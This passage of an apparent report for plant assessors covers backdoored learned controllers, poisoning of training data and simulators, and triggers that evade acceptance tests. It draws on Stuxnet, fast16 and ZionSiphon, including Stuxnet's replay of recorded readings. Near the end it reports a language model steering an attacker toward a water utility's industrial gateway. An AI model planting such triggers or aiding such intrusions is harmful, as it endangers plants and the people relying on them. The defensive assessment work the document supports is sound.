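# Trigger-conditioned sabotage of learned controllers in industrial systems

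## Industrial control, learned controllers and hidden triggers

A learned controller is a controller whose parameters come from data or from trial and error. It can be anything from a simple feedback loop with a few constants fitted to plant records to a neural network that sets valve positions by itself. Someone who can reach the data, the simulator or the finished parameters may be able to give the controller a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour, added deliberately, that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an input pattern, a plant configuration or an operating state, and the controller's response to it is called the triggered action. Without the trigger, the controller does its job, so it can pass ordinary acceptance tests. The assessor, meaning the person or body that decides whether a controller may run in a plant, therefore needs more than good test results.

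### Loops, layers and shutdown systems

A feedback loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a property of the process, such as a temperature or a level. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the value the operator wants, and sends a command to the actuator, usually a valve, pump or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. A cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. The controller and the plant form a closed loop, in which each responds to the other. In an open loop, the actuator follows fixed settings whatever the process does.

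The controller usually runs on a PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that reads the sensors and drives the equipment. A supervisory layer above the PLCs collects their readings, shows them to operators and sends the PLCs new setpoints. A learned controller can work at either level. Its triggered action would be a wrong valve command if it runs on a PLC, or a wrong setpoint, which a healthy PLC would then carry out, if it runs in the supervisory layer.

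Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. NIST notes that this system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls doesn't disable it too, though some newer designs exchange data with the control system or share a device with it. An independent safety system limits the damage a bad controller can do by driving the measured quantities too far. It doesn't prevent harm that occurs within the limits, such as spoiled product or worn-out machinery, and its protection is less reliable where the two systems share hardware.

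### A tank for worked examples

Take a water tank with a floor area of 2 m². Every 10 seconds a controller sets the inflow u, anywhere between 0 and 0.05 m³/s. Users downstream draw an outflow d, normally 0.02 m³/s, which can fall to zero but is never negative. The normal level is 2.0 m and the high limit is 3.0 m. If the present level is x metres, the level one step later is

x + (10/2)(u − d) = x + 5(u − d)

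The factor 10/2 converts a flow rate into a change in water level, because each step lasts ten seconds and the tank has an area of two square metres. An inflow of 0.02 m³/s matches the normal outflow and keeps the level steady. Full inflow raises the level by 0.15 m per step with the normal outflow, and by 0.25 m with no outflow, which is the fastest possible rise. At that rate the water rises from 2.0 m to the limit in four steps, or 40 seconds. With the normal outflow it passes the limit on the seventh step.

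### Four kinds of learned controller

The most familiar kind of learned controller is a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) loop with gains tuned from data. Its command is the sum of three terms, each with its own gain, based on the present error (the gap between measurement and setpoint), the error's running total and its rate of change. The related linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies the whole measured state by gains that minimise a quadratic cost. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues point out in *BADControl* that designers often derive these gains from recorded runs of the system. This exposes the gains to poisoning, which means altering the data, rewards or simulator that a controller learns from.

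In the tank example, a single gain can determine whether the level settles. Suppose the controller uses only the proportional term, so that u = 0.02 + K(2.0 − x). Each step then multiplies any small gap between the level and 2.0 m by 1 − 5K. The gap shrinks by a tenth per step when K = 0.02, but when K = 0.4 the factor is −1 and the level swings from one side of the setpoint to the other without settling. Anyone who can influence the records used to set K can therefore influence whether the plant is stable.

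A second kind is a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that turns the plant's state into a command, and a controller that uses a neural network to compute the command is called a neural controller. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, receives a reward for good outcomes and adjusts the policy to earn more reward over the long run. For the tank, the reward might be higher the closer the level stays to 2.0 m. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) observe in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that training a good policy takes resources many users lack, so these users depend on policies that somebody else trained.

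The learned part can also be a model of the plant inside a planner. A network learns to predict the next level from the present level and flows, in effect replacing the tank equation. The planner runs many candidate inflow sequences through the model, picks the one with the best predicted result, applies its first command and plans again ten seconds later. Alternatively, the learned part can be a forecaster that predicts tomorrow's outflow hour by hour. A conventional optimiser might then use the forecast to schedule pumping for the hours when electricity is cheap.

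The plant model and the forecaster make predictions but do not issue commands, so a backdoor in either would have to work by producing a false prediction, which a sound planner or optimiser would then act on. An assessor who examined only the component that issues the commands would find nothing wrong.

### What counts as a backdoor

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a compact definition for reinforcement learning. Let x be what the controller observes, and let f be the operation that inserts the trigger into an observation. An altered policy has a backdoor if

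altered(x) ≈ clean(x)

altered(f(x)) ≈ target(f(x))

Here "clean" is an unaltered policy for the same task, and "target" is the behaviour the attacker wants. The same two lines apply to a plant model or a forecaster if predictions replace commands.

This form assumes that somebody inserts the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, use a more general one, built on a yes-or-no test B that says whether an input has the trigger feature, however the feature got there:

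altered(x) ≈ clean(x) when B(x) = 0

altered(x) ≈ target(x) when B(x) = 1

For industrial plants the version with B is the more useful, since some triggers need no inserting.

Whether an altered controller counts as stealthy depends on what "≈" means in the first line. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) uses a strict definition: the altered policy gives the same commands as the optimal one in every state that the optimal one visits, and may do anything elsewhere. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, require only that its total reward in the undisturbed system be within a small fraction of the best achievable. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, also compare expected reward with that of an unpoisoned policy. Under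 these looser definitions, an altered controller may issue noticeably different commands from a clean one and still count as stealthy, as long as it does the job about equally well. Under the strict definition, it can match a clean controller's every command in a year of routine logs. Similar performance therefore doesn't show that a controller is clean, and neither do identical commands if the comparison covers only states that the plant normally visits.

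A valve command is a continuous quantity, and an attacker can't expect to hit an exact value, so Rathbun and colleagues measure success by the distance between the controller's action and the attacker's chosen one. That distance doesn't measure the effect on the plant. If the tank's trigger is present for only one step and the controller responds with full inflow, the command matches the attacker's target exactly, but the level rises from 2.0 m to 2.25 m at most. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the attacker's intended effect occurs, so if that effect is an overflow, the rate here is zero.

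PID loops fit the definition less well, because a loop with fixed gains applies the same formula at every moment and has no second behaviour to switch to. In the attack that Burbano and colleagues describe, the poisoned gains make the closed loop amplify a disturbance with one particular rhythm, but the system performs normally without that disturbance. The hidden behaviour is a property of the closed loop, so inspecting the three gains one by one won't reveal it.

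### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An attacker can also fool a controller that nobody has tampered with by feeding it an adversarial input, which is designed to produce a wrong answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish adversarial inputs, which work on an unmodified model, from backdoors, which require the attacker to have changed the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, makes the same distinction and lists attacks on the sensors themselves, such as spoofing and jamming, as another class.

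In practice, it can be hard to tell a planted trigger from a natural weakness. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes image classifiers that have trigger-like weaknesses although nobody planted any. In one example, using images of 224 × 224 pixels, a patch of about 22 × 22 was enough to exploit the natural weakness, compared with about 48 × 48 for a planted trigger. An assessor who finds a small input change that flips a controller's behaviour therefore cannot assume that someone planted it. The defect needs fixing either way, but the controller's parameters alone may not show whether the supplier put it there deliberately.

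Ordinary failure on unfamiliar data also looks similar from the control room, and a single incident is rarely enough to tell it from a backdoor. A neural controller whose training never included a closed outlet valve may respond badly to one, though nobody intended it to. Under the strict definition, a backdoor's hidden behaviour also appears in states that don't occur in normal operation, but the attacker has chosen both the condition and the response. A controller without a backdoor makes haphazard errors in unfamiliar states, some of them harmless, while a backdoored controller has learned the harmful response and repeats it fairly reliably whenever the condition recurs.

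The third related problem is malware on the PLC. Stuxnet, for instance, changed the code on the PLCs that ran uranium centrifuges. Such malware can override a learned controller's commands or falsify its inputs without changing its parameters. Comparing the installed software with a trusted copy can expose the malware, but not a backdoor introduced during training, because the trusted copy also contains the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues note that a policy backdoor exploits the learning process, whereas a conventional intrusion exploits a software flaw.

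### Triggers the attacker sends and triggers the plant supplies

Some triggers require an attacker to act while the controller is in service, for example by falsifying a sensor reading or physically disturbing the plant. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a car near the victim's that speeds up and slows down in a set pattern. Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who observes part of the system's state and slightly perturbs its dynamics, for instance by de-synchronising a motor. Such a trigger may last a single moment or, as Yu and colleagues note, a sequence of steps. In all these cases the attacker needs access twice, first to the controller before it goes into service and later to the plant or its surroundings.

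The trigger can also be the plant's configuration, such as the number of pumps on a line, or a state the plant passes through, such as a start-up or a rare combination of level and flow. A configuration trigger can be present at the target plant from the first day and never appear on the supplier's test bench. In both cases the controller evaluates the hidden condition using measurements from the plant's own sensors, so the attacker needs no contact with the site after installation. Cutting the plant off from outside networks closes many routes for sending a trigger, but it does not prevent this kind of activation. NIST puts the service life of much industrial control technology at 10 to 15 years, which gives even a rare state plenty of time to occur.

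There is less research on plant-supplied triggers. The formal set-up of Rathbun and colleagues excludes them because it requires triggered states to lie outside the set of normal ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes work on triggers made of natural features as scarcer than work on added patterns. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, finds that simple input filtering often fails against such triggers because they look like natural data. Both papers concern images, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to a vector of plant measurements.

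The closest work on controllers is Ashcraft and Karra (2021), *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. They call a trigger "in-distribution" if the environment itself can produce the observation that contains it. Their example is a video game in which the trigger is a ball having a certain position, speed and direction, which is similar to a condition on a level and two flows. In a grid game where the agent must avoid lava, they trained an agent to respond to a particular arrangement of lava squares that the unmodified game could also generate. The agent reached its proper goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the arrangement and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it. This shows that a network can learn to react to a condition that needs no tampering with its inputs, although a small grid game is very different from a refinery.

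An "in-distribution" trigger is not necessarily "plant-supplied". Vyas and colleagues use "in-distribution" for triggers that blend in with normal observations and almost never arise naturally, but that an attacker can cause deliberately. One of their triggers is a missing tile in a game screen, which looks ordinary but can't occur under the game's rules. Such a trigger would pass an input check, but someone would still have to send it.

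An attacker who relies on the plant to produce the trigger must know the plant in advance and gives up control over the timing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add a constraint that follows from the definition: the inputs that carry the trigger must be a small fraction of normal inputs, because on those inputs the controller can't do both its proper task and the attacker's. If the trigger condition is too common, performance suffers and somebody notices. Because the plant can reach the trigger state, often within the operating envelope (the set of plant states and inputs in which the controller is permitted to act), a test can in principle reach it too.

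Suppose the hidden condition in the tank example is an outflow of zero and the triggered action is full inflow. The water level holds steady at 2.0 m in every test at the normal outflow of 0.02 m³/s. Months later, a maintenance crew closes the outlet valve. The water reaches the 3.0 m limit 40 seconds later unless a runtime filter (a simple, separately checked component that blocks or corrects commands) or the safety instrumented system intervenes. A single acceptance test with the outlet closed would have exposed the fault. That test is easy to think of when there is one valve, but a real plant has far more combinations of equipment and operating state than anyone can test.

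## Sabotage that waited for its target: Stuxnet, fast16 and ZionSiphon

Three pieces of malware are useful precedents for a controller with a hidden trigger. Stuxnet attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing the code on PLCs. fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations by changing the simulation programs on Windows computers. ZionSiphon was meant to sabotage Israeli water plants by changing settings files and PLC values, but it doesn't work. None of the three altered a learned controller, but each tied a harmful action to a narrow condition, as a backdoor does. Analysts have taken the code apart, so an assessor can see what the condition was, what hid the effect and how the code was discovered.

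### Stuxnet

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz ran thousands of gas centrifuges in groups called cascades. The fast-spinning rotors often broke. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the protection system that kept the plant running anyway. The system's PLCs closed valves around any centrifuge that began to vibrate, and opened a relief valve wherever the gas pressure then rose too far.

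Stuxnet had two payloads (the parts of a malicious program that do the damage). The early one, known from a 2007 sample, attacked this protection system. It infected only PLCs with a matching configuration, and placed itself between the PLC's ordinary program and the plant's wiring. Most of the time it passed sensor readings in and valve commands out unchanged, so the ordinary program ran the plant normally. Meanwhile, it monitored the process for a combination of conditions that, as Langner puts it, might occur "only once in a blue moon".

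When that combination occurred, the payload recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The ordinary program kept running, but it responded to the recording, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Operators' screens and any software alarms received the recording too. Meanwhile, the payload blocked the outflow of gas and kept the relief valves shut, so the pressure in the centrifuges rose.

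Both conditions, the configuration and the operating state, came from the plant. Langner notes that the attackers had no technical means of switching off the code on an infected PLC. He adds that protection systems often run on the same hardware as ordinary controls, and that their extra reliability features were never designed to withstand an attacker. An assessor who relies on a protective layer to contain a bad controller should therefore ask whether the same person could alter both.

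The later payload, which Langner dates to 2009, targeted different PLCs, which set the rotor speeds. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, describes how it worked. Malware on the computer used to program a PLC checked the PLC's model, then searched its configuration for a minimum number of motor drives from two particular manufacturers. If either check failed, it left the PLC alone. On a matching PLC, the added code monitored the drives until they had run at their expected speeds for about 13 days. It waited two more hours, changed the speeds for 15 minutes and handed control back. About 27 days later it changed the speeds again, this time for 50 minutes, and it then continued to alternate between 15-minute and 50-minute changes.

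According to Langner, this payload suspended the ordinary program, which left the last speeds from before the attack in the PLC's memory. It did not replay a recording, although most accounts of Stuxnet claim that it did. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the old values on the screen looked right. Symantec found that the malware also hid its own code, so an engineer who used an infected computer to read back the PLC's program would not have seen the added blocks. But in the longer runs the rotors slowed almost to a stop and sped up again, and Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

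The later version spread far beyond its target. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Roughly 60 per cent of them were in Iran, and their addresses came from more than 155 countries. The sabotage code had nothing to act on unless a computer was attached to a matching PLC.

That spread led to Stuxnet's discovery. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported a worm that copied itself through a previously unknown flaw in Windows, and by August Symantec had traced it to the PLCs. The early version had not attracted such attention because it looked much like an ordinary engineering project. Someone submitted a sample of it to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, in 2007, but nobody identified it as malware until six years later, using the later version as a guide. Symantec, working from later samples in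 which the pressure payload was present but inactive, had earlier judged that payload unfinished, though it acknowledged that the payload might once have been in use. Neither Langner nor Symantec attributes the discovery to anything odd in the plant's behaviour.

Stuxnet's code shows in detail what the attackers intended, but how much damage it did remains uncertain. Langner notes that no information is available on how many PLCs it infected. The problems international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could, in theory, have had another cause. Centrifuges were failing there anyway, and in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in reserve. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back two years.

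Langner also argues that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, so that Iranian engineers would blame a poor design, rather than to destroy the plant all at once. The later attack even left the protection system working, so it would have isolated each broken centrifuge as usual, and a few isolated centrifuges were normal at Natanz. If he is right, the attackers intended any damage to be hard to prove. At a plant with a high normal failure rate, a good deal of sabotage can take place before the incident records look abnormal.

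### fast16

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), published in April by the company's research team SentinelLabs, describes malware that falsified calculations, whereas Stuxnet falsified what operators saw of a real process. The malware's core components date from about 2005. It infected Windows computers and altered simulation programs, which engineers use to predict how a structure or material will behave before they build or test anything. It didn't control any machinery, so any harm would have come from people acting on wrong results.

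The malware identified its targets with a component that loaded early in the computer's start-up. This component examined programs as the computer read them from disk, picked out those built with one particular compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program), and compared their instructions with 101 rules. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the patterns in these rules. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and those files were precision tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics.

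Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up analysis from May 2026, confirmed two of the target programs and found a further condition inside the altered code. The tampering took effect only in full-scale simulations of explosions, and only once the simulated material reached a particular state. Symantec concluded from that state that the attackers were after nuclear weapons research. Engineers also use these programs to study vehicle crashes, and a crash study on an infected machine would have given correct results. So a user who tested the software on ordinary problems with known answers would not have detected the tampering.

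Fast16 also avoided places where somebody might notice it. It did not install itself on a computer where it found any of 18 signs of security software, and Symantec found that it stayed within the target's own network. These limits probably help explain why, unlike Stuxnet's later version, it stayed unknown for so long.

Within that network, though, fast16 spread deliberately. An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer, and SentinelOne observes that this would have exposed the malware if the other computer was clean. Because fast16 copied itself to other machines on the site, the second run would probably contain the same error as the first, making the engineer more confident in the wrong result.

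Symantec notes that fast16 changed single output values without changing related ones, so an expert might also have caught it by spotting results that didn't fit together. Someone may have done so. The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of a target program, and the attackers appear to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec tentatively suggests that a user saw something strange and went back to the old version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. This is a guess from the order of the rules, and Symantec says the users' reaction remains unclear.

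As with Stuxnet, nothing on the public record indicates that a wrong result led to the discovery of fast16. SentinelOne's researchers were looking for the earliest Windows malware that contained a particular scripting language when they found a file that had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade with almost no detections. A reference inside it matched a driver name in US National Security Agency material leaked in 2017, which was listed with a note to operators that there was nothing to see. fast16 was exposed about two decades after it was built, and SentinelOne has still not identified every program it was designed to alter.

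Fast16 is the closest of the three cases to sabotage of a learned controller, because engineers also train and test controllers in simulators. A simulator that is accurate except in one class of runs could pass its error on to a controller trained in it, which would be another way to plant a trigger in a neural network.

### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon was also meant to wait for its target, but its developer couldn't make it work. The security company Darktrace described it in April 2026 as malware for sabotaging Israeli water treatment and desalination plants by raising chlorine doses and water pressure. *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the program was supposed to act only if the computer's network address lay in certain Israeli ranges and the computer showed signs of belonging to a water plant. Otherwise, it was supposed to delete itself.

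The first check doesn't work. Darktrace found that the program failed to recognise its target country even when the address lay within the listed ranges, so at a real Israeli desalination plant it would have started to remove itself. Darktrace leaves open whether somebody disabled the check on purpose, set it up wrongly or hadn't finished it. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* (2026) attributes the failure to an encoding error that makes the check always fail, and likewise found that the clean-up routine often ran instead of the attack.

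Other analysts think Darktrace overstated the significance of the program. Dragos, an industrial security firm, accepts in *ZionSiphon* that a small fix would get the program past its location check, but argues that the attack would still fail. The program looks for desalination software under process and folder names that don't exist, probably because a language model made them up. Dragos also found errors in the self-deletion routine, so the program may not have removed itself cleanly from every machine it reached.

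Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* reaches much the same conclusion and explains what a working attack on chlorine would require. Plants don't keep their chlorine setpoint in a standard place, so an attacker needs the particular site's documents or earlier access to it. Even then, the dosing pump limits the attack, because engineers size it for the flows it will normally treat. A pump built to supply 2 parts per million can't supply 1,000.

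ZionSiphon was also poorly concealed. It took the name of an ordinary Windows process and scrambled some of its text, but according to Nozomi it left its most revealing labels readable and logged its reason for deleting itself. These disguises would not have hidden a change in the water from a plant's own quality monitors. Analysts found the program in public malware collections, where it had circulated since mid-2025, and DomainTools saw no public evidence of a live campaign using it.

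So a narrow trigger condition is also a weak point for the attacker. It has to be true at the target and false nearly everywhere else, and an attacker who can't rehearse at the real site may not learn of a mistake until the attack fails to trigger. Stuxnet was far better engineered but ran the same risk. Langner points out that changes to the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade would have made the pressure attack useless, and that Iran did make such changes over time.

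An assessor can't count on this kind of luck. The fast16 attackers adapted to as many as ten builds of their target software, which suggests that a patient attacker can update a trigger condition when the target changes. A recent configuration change may have helped a plant avoid one trigger, but someone who still has access to the controller's updates can add another.

### What an assessor can take from the three cases

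**Tests away from the target won't trigger sabotage that depends on a condition only the target meets.** Suppose the hidden condition in the tank example is a second tank on the same supply line. A test bench with one tank could run for a year, through every level and outflow, without meeting that condition. Testing in the plant's own configuration solves that problem, but Stuxnet's later payload shows that it may not be enough. The plant ran normally for about 13 days after infection, so a one-week acceptance trial at Natanz would have found nothing. After that, the two alternating runs took up 65 minutes out of about every 53 days, or roughly one minute in 1,200.

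A longer trial would have been more likely to include a run, but people might still have missed it because the screens showed normal speeds throughout. A trial needs both to last long enough to include a run and to use accurate measurements.

**A cross-check has to be independent of anything the attacker could have altered.** In the fast16 case, the second computer had the same malware as the first. The alarms at Natanz were separate from the control program but took their readings from the same infected PLC. With a learned controller, the equivalent mistake would be to compare the commands of two copies of one neural network, which will agree on every input, including the trigger, because they have the same parameters. Two separately trained networks are a better check, unless both learned from the same poisoned records or in the same altered simulator.

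In the tank example, the level display might get its readings through the PLC that runs the controller. If malware on the PLC replayed old readings, the display would keep showing 2.0 m while the water rose to the 3.0 m limit. A float switch in the tank, wired directly to its own alarm, would still set it off. A practical way to judge a proposed cross-check is to list what someone would have to change to make both results wrong. If changing a single file, dataset or device would be enough, the second result adds very little.

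Another check, which needs no second controller, is whether the readings are physically consistent. Water that flows in and doesn't flow out must raise the level, so a constant level reading with full inflow and a closed outlet is evidence of a fault. fast16 may have had a weakness of this kind, in that the one value it altered would no longer match the others. The check fails if an attacker falsifies all the related readings together, as Stuxnet's early payload nearly did when it replayed a whole set of recorded signals.

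**Selective sabotage needs detailed knowledge of the plant.** Symantec thinks Stuxnet's developers needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control hardware for testing, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, with others in support. Langner infers that they must also have tested the attack on a working cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have reacted differently. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. ZionSiphon was built without this preparation, and Dragos thinks making it work would take months of research and probably a break-in at the intended victim.

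The need for detailed knowledge of the target protects some plants better than others. Natanz was unusual, but Langner warns that power stations, substations and chemical plants mostly use standard designs from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who understands one site can apply most of that knowledge to the next. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can also skip the costly work of hiding the attack.

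A learned controller may lower the barrier further. Stuxnet's developers had to obtain the details of the plant from outside, but whoever trains a controller from plant data routinely receives months of operating records and perhaps a simulator of the site. An assessor can ask the supplier for a list of the people who hold that material and can also change the controller before it goes into service.

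## Where learned controllers run plants, and who could reach them

Learned controllers already set valve positions in working plants, though the published examples are few. The harm a backdoor could do depends largely on the controller's authority, meaning what it is allowed to change without a person's agreement. A controller with little authority only advises an operator, who decides whether to act. One with more authority changes setpoints within limits, and an ordinary PLC loop then moves the valves. A controller with full authority commands the valves, pumps or motors itself.

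### Deployments and their authority

The best-documented case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional control couldn't hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning policy to adjust the valves instead. The policy ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 and then for most of a year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, which Yokogawa (2023) called a world first for direct control of a plant by reinforcement learning.

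In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, an ENEOS manager says the plant's control policy has been running for more than four years without model-related problems. The policy commands two valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic rules that stop equipment in unsafe conditions) remain active, and operators can switch the policy off.

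A more recent installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia has gone further. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling a core process there, acid gas removal, which strips carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the agents took over in three phases, and the companies were still evaluating the installation in detail when they announced it. Fadhili therefore did not yet have a record of routine service like Yokkaichi's.

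Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, a post from August 2018, describes an older example, a system that ran the cooling in several of the company's data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met a set of safety constraints, then sent the commands to the data centre, where the local control system verified them. An earlier version had only made recommendations for staff to carry out. The post does not show whether the system still runs in 2026.

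Nearly all of these accounts come from the companies that built or bought the controllers, which have an interest in presenting them as successes. None covers a power grid or a waterworks, so they can't show how far learned control has spread there.

### How authority limits the harm

When a controller only advises, a triggered action does nothing until an operator accepts it. ENEOS Materials kept its policy in an advisory role for six months, during which operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the accepted valve settings into the control system themselves. This gave the plant a long, low-risk test, although six months doesn't cover a full year of weather.

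The protection depends on operators who are willing to refuse. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at Yokkaichi recall that operators phoned during the first 35 days of direct control to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it operated the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators are now comfortable with it, and plant staff say they learn from its unexpected moves. This is good if the controller hasn't been sabotaged, but operators who have often seen strange commands turn out well may wait longer to stop a harmful one.

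The limits on the setpoint matter most for a controller that changes setpoints. Suppose the learned controller in the tank example may choose any target level between 1.8 and 2.2 m, and a sound PLC loop keeps the tank at that target. The worst steady result of a triggered action is then a level of 2.2 m, 0.8 m below the high limit. The controller could still wear out the pump by switching the target back and forth.

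Limits on a direct command give weaker protection, because the tank accumulates whatever flows in. Suppose the controller sets the inflow itself, but only between 0.015 and 0.025 m³/s. At the highest permitted inflow and the normal outflow, the level rises by 0.025 m per step and reaches the level limit after 40 steps, or 400 seconds. With the outlet closed, it gets there in 80 seconds, compared with 40 seconds at full inflow. The narrow range therefore slows the rise but doesn't keep the water below the level limit. That requires another safeguard, such as a runtime filter that takes account of the level, or the safety instrumented system.

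A controller can do costly harm even within good limits. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the Yokkaichi policy cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. If a controller like this returned steam use to the manual level, the plant would use about two-thirds more steam than it does now. The plant ran at that level for years, so the change alone might not set off an alarm.

Control Global quotes the ENEOS manager's rule that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The rule is sound, but the fallback also needs maintenance. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had failed there, so switching the policy off means returning to frequent manual adjustment. That works as long as the operators on shift can still make those adjustments, which the policy took over in 2022.

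### Who can change the model

At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. Yokogawa had developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. ENEOS Materials supplied data and knowledge of the process, at first entirely online. Yokogawa later used the data to revise the policy, and plant staff have since been working on another version. At least four groups could therefore affect what the policy does: those who maintain the algorithm's code, build the simulator, supply the plant records or install a revision. Nothing suggests that any of them has misused this access.

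The version history of even this well-publicised controller takes some effort to follow. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It reported in a later case study that a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the plant changes did not require the revision. An assessor would still need to know which version is running and which passed the tests.

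Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that at Fadhili, Yokogawa built the simulator, trained the agents in it, evaluated their reliability and connected them to its own plant control system. There are good engineering reasons to give one supplier all of this work, but a single corrupted simulator could then distort both the training and any evaluation that relied on it.

Who can alter a learned controller also depends on where it runs. In 2023 Yokogawa launched a service that puts its learned controllers on edge controllers, which are computers near the equipment, and offers customers help with maintenance and operation. Altering such a controller requires access to that computer or to the supplier's update process. Google's 2018 design ran in the cloud on a five-minute cycle, so anyone able to change the hosted model could have done so between cycles without needing access to the data centre.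 The local control system would have checked the resulting commands, but a command can pass that check and still be wrong for the conditions at the time.

If a supplier uses the same training code for many customers, a malicious change to that code could reach every plant whose controller was trained with it, whereas tampering with one site's records would normally affect only that site.

### What attackers can do

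Outsiders who want to alter a learned controller have to break into one of these companies or into the plant, and there is recent evidence of attempts at both. In August 2026, five US government agencies warned that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in the United States that are exposed to the internet or poorly protected (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The targeted PLCs include models built for safety functions. The agencies judge that the attackers are studying the sites and developing tools to cause disruption later.

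The agencies also warn that owners who give service companies remote access may not realise that their PLCs are exposed. A supplier that updates a learned controller over the network needs the same kind of access, so installing the controller can make a plant remotely accessible when it wasn't before.

Attackers are also gathering the knowledge that selective sabotage requires. *Launched*, Dragos' announcement of its 2026 annual report, describes a group that surveyed US industrial devices between March and July 2025. The group targeted operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together, which Dragos interprets as mapping whole control loops. Another group copied configuration files and alarm data to learn what makes a process stop. A third runs years-long supply-chain campaigns, using fake recruiter profiles to approach plant operations staff. Dragos sells protection against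 such groups, and mapping a loop is still some way from damaging a plant. But the stolen files are much like those an engineer would use to build a simulator of the site.

The attacks of spring 2026 show how much process knowledge matters. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", with ZionSiphon as a prime example. The report contrasts them with an attack on an Israeli food plant, where the intruders understood refrigeration well enough to make a cooling system fail. The attack destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Help Net Security concludes that access is comparatively easy to get, but the process knowledge needed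 for physical sabotage is scarce.

AI may make that knowledge less scarce. In an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a language model pointed out an industrial gateway to an attacker who had been looking for data to steal. The attempt on the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind it. This was the first documented attempt by AI to reach industrial equipment, and Kaspersky's researchers call it tentative. They expect that attackers will eventually exploit what public models are learning from the industrial firms that use them.

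An experiment by the security company Forescout gives a rough idea of the remaining technical difficulty. Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC model and used Claude, an AI model, to adapt it to a similar PLC. They succeeded, but only after a researcher repeatedly corrected the AI and redirected it when it got stuck. The last stage alone cost $535.74 in usage fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days. When they tried to extend the attack, the AI's code permanently disabled the PLC. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI, though it expects the cost and the need for expert help to fall as models improve.

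The experiment concerned one flaw in one device and did not include any attempt to plant a backdoor in a learned controller. It shows that AI can help an expert gain control of a PLC. Someone with that control can override a learned controller outright, so making break-ins easier doesn't by itself make backdoors more likely.

### Why choose a backdoor when simpler attacks work?

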